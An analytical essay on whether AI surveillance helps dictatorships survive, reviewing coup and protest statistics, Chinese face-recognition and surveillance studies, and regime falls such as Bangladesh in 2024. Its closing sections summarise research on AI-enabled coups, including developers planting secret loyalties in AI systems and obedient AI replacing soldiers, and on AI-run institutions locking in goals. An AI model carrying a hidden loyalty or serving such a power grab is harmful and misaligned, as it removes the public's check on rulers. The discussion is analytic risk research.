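Between 1946 and 2008, 303 dictators lost power unconstitutionally in ways that Svolik could identify in *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule*. Regime insiders removed 205 of them, or 68%. Popular uprisings removed 32, and another 30 stepped down under public pressure to democratise. Assassins killed 20, and foreign powers removed 16. The count leaves out dictators who died naturally or left office through elections or other constitutional procedures.

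But a regime can outlive its leader. Leonid Brezhnev replaced Nikita Khrushchev in 1964, and the Soviet Communist Party ruled for another 27 years. *Digital Repression in Autocracies* (Frantz, Kendall-Taylor and Wright, 2020) therefore counts regimes rather than leaders. Coups ended about a third of the 198 dictatorships that fell between 1946 and 2000, and protests ended 16%. Of those that fell from 2001 to 2017, coups ended about 9% and protests 23%. Elections ended about as many as protests did, and many of those elections took place during mass protests. *The Rising Threat of Revolt in Autocracies* (Kendall-Taylor and Frantz) attributes part of the decline in coups to changes in Western foreign policy after the Cold War.

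Authoritarian rule often continues after a regime ends. Geddes, Wright and Frantz report in *Autocratic Breakdown and Regime Transitions* that about half of all regime changes replace one autocracy with another. How long a regime lasts also depends on how it is defined. Geddes and colleagues treat Iran from 1925 to 1979 as one regime, whereas Djuve, Knutsen and Wig (2018), in *Patterns of Regime Breakdown since the French Revolution*, count a new regime after the Anglo-Soviet invasion of 1941 and another after the coup of 1953. Djuve and colleagues also found that regimes were more likely to break down in poor countries and in countries with weak economic growth.

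Surveillance affects protest most directly, because police can arrest organisers before a crowd forms. A ruler can also use it to watch generals and ministers. It helps much less when a government is losing a war or has run out of money. It also cannot settle a succession, which depends largely on bargaining. Before Bashar al-Assad inherited the Syrian presidency in 2000, his father had spent years removing possible rivals and winning over old comrades, business leaders and party officials.

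### Face recognition and local unrest in China

Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) provide the most careful evidence that AI helps an authoritarian government in *AI-tocracy*. They collected 9,267 episodes of unrest in China that news media reported between 2014 and 2020, then searched almost three million government contracts for purchases from 7,837 facial-recognition companies. In one contract, a city police department in Heilongjiang province ordered a system covering at least 30 million people.

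When unrest in a prefecture, the level of government between province and county, rose by one standard deviation, police purchases of this software rose by about 0.2 standard deviations in the next quarter. This makes the software's effect on unrest hard to measure. A simple comparison might show more unrest where police had more AI, but only because they had bought it in response to earlier unrest.

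Beraja and colleagues used the weather to get round this problem. An algorithm identified which combinations of 18 weather measures and same-day unrest elsewhere in China predicted local unrest. The same conditions produced less unrest in prefectures whose police already owned more AI. One standard deviation more police AI reduced the conditions' effect on unrest by about a quarter, and a similar increase in both AI and high-resolution cameras reduced it by about half. Cameras alone made no clear difference. Neither did AI bought by hospitals, schools and other public bodies, so the result probably does not reflect a general enthusiasm for technology in calmer places.

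Unlike the weather, the amount of AI that police own is not close to random, and prefectures with more of it may also have tightened control in ways the tests missed. The main estimate is also imprecise, with a standard error about half its size. China's regime stayed in power throughout the period, so the study measures local unrest rather than the regime's survival. Beraja and colleagues say they are not claiming that China owes its stability mainly to AI.

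The companies benefited as well. Two years after its first police contract from a prefecture with recent unrest, a company had produced about ten more software products (48.6% more) than the researchers would otherwise have expected. Some were for commercial customers. These companies also became about three times as likely to start exporting. Chinese police may therefore be paying for improvements that other governments can later buy.

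Police forces that bought AI hired fewer people the following year, and a larger share of the recruits worked at desks instead of on patrol. The software seems to have saved some labour, but the police still needed people to act on its results.

### Better information and more arrests

Xu (2020) argues in *To Repress or to Co-opt?* that better information leads rulers to replace broad spending with targeted arrests. A ruler who cannot tell determined opponents from mildly dissatisfied citizens has to spend money on everyone, for instance on clinics and pensions, to keep the dissatisfied from joining the opponents. Once police can identify the determined opponents, arresting them is cheaper.

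To test this, Xu studied about 3,000 Chinese counties and the Golden Shield, a national police programme of population databases, identity checks, internet monitoring and, later, street cameras. The government introduced it in stages, so Xu could compare changes in counties that had it with those in counties that did not. If arrests rose by three in the first group and by one in the second, Xu would attribute the extra two to surveillance. The comparison is valid only if both groups would have followed the same trend without the programme.

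Counties that completed the first phase by 2005 later spent between 4% and 12% more on public security, depending on the statistical method. In the second phase, 660 pilot counties received camera systems between 2008 and 2012. Each then held about 0.1 more new political prisoners a year. The average was 0.13, and Xu describes the increase as almost a doubling. In this case, coercion increased while surveillance replaced benefits, as spending on welfare and agriculture grew more slowly in counties with the first-phase system.

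The causal evidence is fairly strong, because arrests had followed nearly the same trend in both groups of counties before the last wave of cameras, and past arrests did not predict which counties the government chose. But the prisoner data come from lists compiled by human rights organizations, which miss cases the organizations never learned about. Much of the equipment also predates modern face recognition, so the evidence is more about digital surveillance than about AI.

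The effect did not last, and by 2017 pilot counties and other counties had similar numbers of new political prisoners. Xu suggests that police may already have arrested most dissidents, or that people may have learned to hide, but could not test either idea. Chen and Zhan, in *Does digital surveillance boost citizen compliance?*, argue that surveillance also makes Chinese citizens more obedient in everyday matters, but that this effect weakens as they get used to being watched and reconsider the risk of punishment.

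### Do digitally repressive regimes survive longer?

Answering this question requires comparing regimes that fell with regimes that survived, which neither Chinese study can do. Frantz and colleagues combined expert ratings of six practices, such as filtering the internet and monitoring social media, into an index of digital repression and compared it with 41 regime collapses between 2001 and 2017. In an average year, about 3.7% of dictatorships fell. A regime that scored one unit higher on the index, slightly more than a standard deviation, had a yearly risk of collapse about 1.3 percentage points lower.

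That figure comes from comparing different regimes. Frantz and colleagues adjusted for income and several other differences, but strong governments may still be better at surviving and at controlling the internet. When they tested whether a regime became safer as its own digital repression increased, they found an effect close to zero. Even the result from comparing regimes was not statistically significant under two other common methods. But with only 41 collapses in the data, the study could easily have missed a modest benefit.

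The index does not measure AI, either. A government can score highly by shutting down the internet, which needs no AI at all.

The findings on protest were clearer. When a regime increased its digital repression by one unit, the chance of at least one protest in the following year fell by 4 to 6 percentage points, from an average of 58%. Most protests do not bring down a government, which may be why the drop in protests did not make regimes last measurably longer.

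Torture and political killings also tended to increase along with digital repression, perhaps because governments that watched and censored more had a better idea of whom to use violence on. The same three researchers' data therefore point against their earlier claim in Foreign Affairs (2020) that citizens who assume software is watching them change their behaviour "without the regime having to resort to physical repression".

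### From 20 years to 40

Suppose a regime has a 5% chance of ending each year. If that chance never changes, its expected life is 1 ÷ 0.05, or 20 years. A technology that cuts the yearly chance to 2.5% would double the expected life to 40 years. People living under the regime could spend their whole lives without political freedom, though its rule would still be far from permanent.

| Yearly chance of ending | Expected life | Chance of lasting 50 years | Chance of lasting 100 years |
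|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 20 years | 8% | 0.6% |
| 2.5% | 40 years | 28% | 8% |
| 1% | 100 years | 61% | 37% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 years | 95% | 90% |

The effect that Frantz and colleagues found when comparing regimes would be roughly this size if it were causal. It would lower a regime's yearly risk of ending from 3.7% to 2.4% and raise its expected life from 27 to 42 years. Their estimate for changes within a regime would leave its expected life at about 27 years.

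Protests brought down only 23% of the dictatorships that fell between 2001 and 2017, so eliminating protest would have a limited effect. If surveillance had prevented all of those collapses and changed nothing else, the yearly risk of a dictatorship falling would have dropped from 3.7% to about 2.8%, giving an expected life of 35 years. Preventing all the collapses caused by elections and coups as well would have raised expected life to about 60 years. These estimates are rough, partly because the 3.7% leaves out foreign invasions. They also assume that a ruler who survives a protest is no more likely to fall to a coup soon afterwards.

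Real risks also change over time. An ageing ruler or a recession can make a stable regime fragile within a year, so a long average lifespan does not mean a government is safe at any particular moment.

### The dictator's dilemma

Fear makes people hide what they think, so the more people fear a ruler, the less the ruler can learn about who is loyal. The economist Ronald Wintrobe called this the dictator's dilemma. Xu argues that digital surveillance eases it, because police can read messages and track movements without asking people what they think.

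The political scientist Eddie Yang disagrees in *The Limits of AI for Authoritarian Control*. A model learns from whatever people dare to write and censors leave online. Using data on Chinese censorship, Yang found that AI became less accurate at identifying posts to censor as existing censorship and repression increased. The drop was larger during crises, when people started to write what they thought. More of the same data did not easily solve the problem, but material from freer countries helped, so censors may benefit from the open internet they block at home.

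Suppose 300 people in a town of 1,000 oppose the government, but 270 of them post praise for it. A model trained on the posts will identify only 30 opponents, or 3% of the town, when the true figure is 30%. If the other 270 decide during a crisis that it is safe to speak, opposition will suddenly seem to increase tenfold, though nobody has changed their mind.

In *Spirals of Delusion*, Farrell, Newman and Wallace (2022) are more concerned that AI could mislead autocrats themselves. Subordinates already tell autocrats what they want to hear. A model trained on those subordinates' reports will reproduce the flattery, and the leader may trust it more because it comes from a machine. Decisions based on the model then produce new data that seem to confirm it. For example, software trained on the careless village checks in Xinjiang would classify unchecked people as safe.

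One reply is that police can find an organiser without knowing what people think. Records of calls, payments and movements are harder to fake than a post praising the president. The Chinese studies suggest that such systems reduce local unrest and increase arrests. Governments can also let people complain about some things. Frantz and colleagues cite research showing that Chinese censors often leave posts about local corruption online, which helps the leadership monitor its own officials.

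These replies are persuasive about catching individuals but less so about judging public opinion. A government may have the address of every known dissident without knowing how many of their neighbours would join them.

The Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Strong Yet Brittle* argues that authoritarian governments increasingly need information technology for economic growth and administration, and that this dependence will become a weakness. A government that cuts off the internet to stop a protest also stops businesses from trading and may disable some of its own monitoring.

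### Governments that fell anyway

Six of the 20 regimes with the highest average digital repression scores between 2000 and 2017 have fallen. An American-led invasion removed Saddam Hussein in Iraq in 2003. Mass protests brought down the rulers of Tunisia and Egypt in 2011. The Sudanese army deposed Omar al-Bashir in 2019 after months of demonstrations. In 2024, Sheikh Hasina fled Bangladesh and Bashar al-Assad fled Syria.

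Hasina had governed Bangladesh since 2009, and her government had a national centre for monitoring telephone and internet traffic. In July 2024 students protested against a quota reserving government jobs for the families of veterans of the 1971 independence war. The government cut off the internet, imposed a curfew and sent armed police against the crowds. The United Nations human rights office later estimated that as many as 1,400 people had died. The killings turned a dispute about jobs into a movement to remove Hasina. In early August the army's commanders decided their troops would not fire on civilians to enforce the curfew, and on 5 August she left for India.

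Surveillance is most useful while a movement is small enough for the police to arrest its organisers. In Bangladesh, hundreds of thousands of opponents were in the streets, and the police could easily find them without it. Once crowds are that large, the government's survival depends on whether soldiers will fire on them.

Other rulers have fallen in the same way. Svolik describes how Nicolae Ceaușescu, the Romanian dictator whose secret police were notorious for their informers, ordered his forces to disperse a hostile crowd in Bucharest in December 1989. The army stopped using force as the protests spread, and within three days Ceaușescu was under arrest. In Syria in 2024, many of Assad's soldiers abandoned their positions as rebels advanced on Damascus.

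None of this proves that surveillance was useless, since Hasina or Assad might have fallen years earlier without it. Neither had anything like China's face-recognition network. Iran ranked just above Bangladesh on the index, yet Reuters reported in October 2026 that its government had withstood months of American and Israeli attacks as well as the protests. One of many differences between the two countries is that Iran's security forces were still willing to kill.

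### Ruling without soldiers and officials

If rulers fall when soldiers refuse orders, AI that could replace the soldiers would do far more to keep rulers in power than better cameras would. According to Svolik, a dictator rarely controls enough resources to rule alone, so must share power with generals, party leaders and others. Their ability to remove the dictator is the only effective limit on what the dictator can do to them. Several writers argue that advanced AI could end dictators' dependence on these people.

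*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) describes three ways a small group could use AI to take power. A head of government could replace officials and soldiers with AI systems that are loyal to one person rather than the law. Someone who helps develop the systems could build in a secret loyalty, which would go unnoticed until the army depended on those systems. Or a few people could keep the most capable AI to themselves and use it to plan a takeover, break into computer networks and design weapons. The paper is concerned about democracies as well as dictatorships, because an elected leader with an obedient automated army would no longer need anyone's consent to stay in office.

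A ruler who replaces human commanders with copies of a single, thoroughly tested AI model may face a much smaller risk of mutiny. Suppose a ruler orders 100 human commanders to fire on a crowd, and each has an independent 2% chance of refusing. The chance that all of them obey is 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 13%, and one refusal may encourage others. Copies of the same AI model will probably all obey or all refuse, so any failure would affect the whole army.

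In *The Totalitarian Threat* (2008), the economist Bryan Caplan argued that Soviet and Chinese totalitarianism had softened mainly because the leaders who followed Stalin and Mao were less committed to it, and also because people could compare it with life in freer and richer countries. He thought new technology could weaken both influences. Surveillance would expose doubters, personality tests could keep them out of the leadership, and life-extending medicine would delay a ruler's succession. A world government would leave no freer country for comparison. Caplan estimated a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government would arise within a thousand years and last for at least another thousand, but admitted that this involved a lot of guesswork.

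In *Artificial General Intelligence and Lock-In*, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022) consider AI that can do all the mental work people do. An institution run by such AI could store its goals as digital data, keep many copies and correct any errors. Its AI systems would not age or gradually change goals, and it could restore an earlier version of any system that began to behave differently. They argue that if the world's main economic and military powers set up such an institution and let it defend itself, it could pursue the same goals for millions of years. They claim that this would be technically possible, not that it is likely.

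### What permanent rule would require

A dictator could achieve this kind of permanence only if machines did the physical work of repression as well as the office work. The machines would also have to keep following the dictator's orders, and no rival inside or outside the country could be strong enough to defeat them.

Physical work is a serious obstacle to replacing people with AI. Software can read a million messages, but somebody still has to arrest people, guard prisons, repair drones and keep the power stations running. Robots might eventually do all this, but the ruler would then depend on a different group of people, including the engineers who maintain the AI and the foreign companies that supply its chips. A smaller group may be easier to watch and reward than an army, but each member would have more power to do harm.

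An AI system's loyalty is also hard to verify. The system might behave well in every test and still misunderstand an order or contain a loyalty that one of its developers had hidden. Secret loyalties threaten dictators as much as elected governments. A security chief who controlled the automated guards could remove the ruler quickly, without winning over any generals. Since insiders have removed most of the dictators who lost power by force, AI might make individual rulers less secure.

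A coup like that would probably replace one autocracy with another. Individual regimes could then fall sooner while authoritarian rule lasted longer, because ordinary people would have lost their main way of ending it, which is to persuade soldiers and officials to stop cooperating.

Supporters of the lock-in argument can reply that these dangers belong mostly to the transition. A ruler who survived it could spend decades testing the systems and removing people from sensitive jobs, and the yearly risk of collapse might fall towards zero. That would be a far greater change than the surveillance studies have found. A regime needs a yearly risk of about 0.07%, roughly one-fiftieth of the recent average, to have an even chance of lasting a thousand years. Nearly every cause of collapse would have to disappear, since a 1% yearly chance of losing a war would by itself limit the regime's expected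 life to about 100 years, however reliably the machines obeyed.
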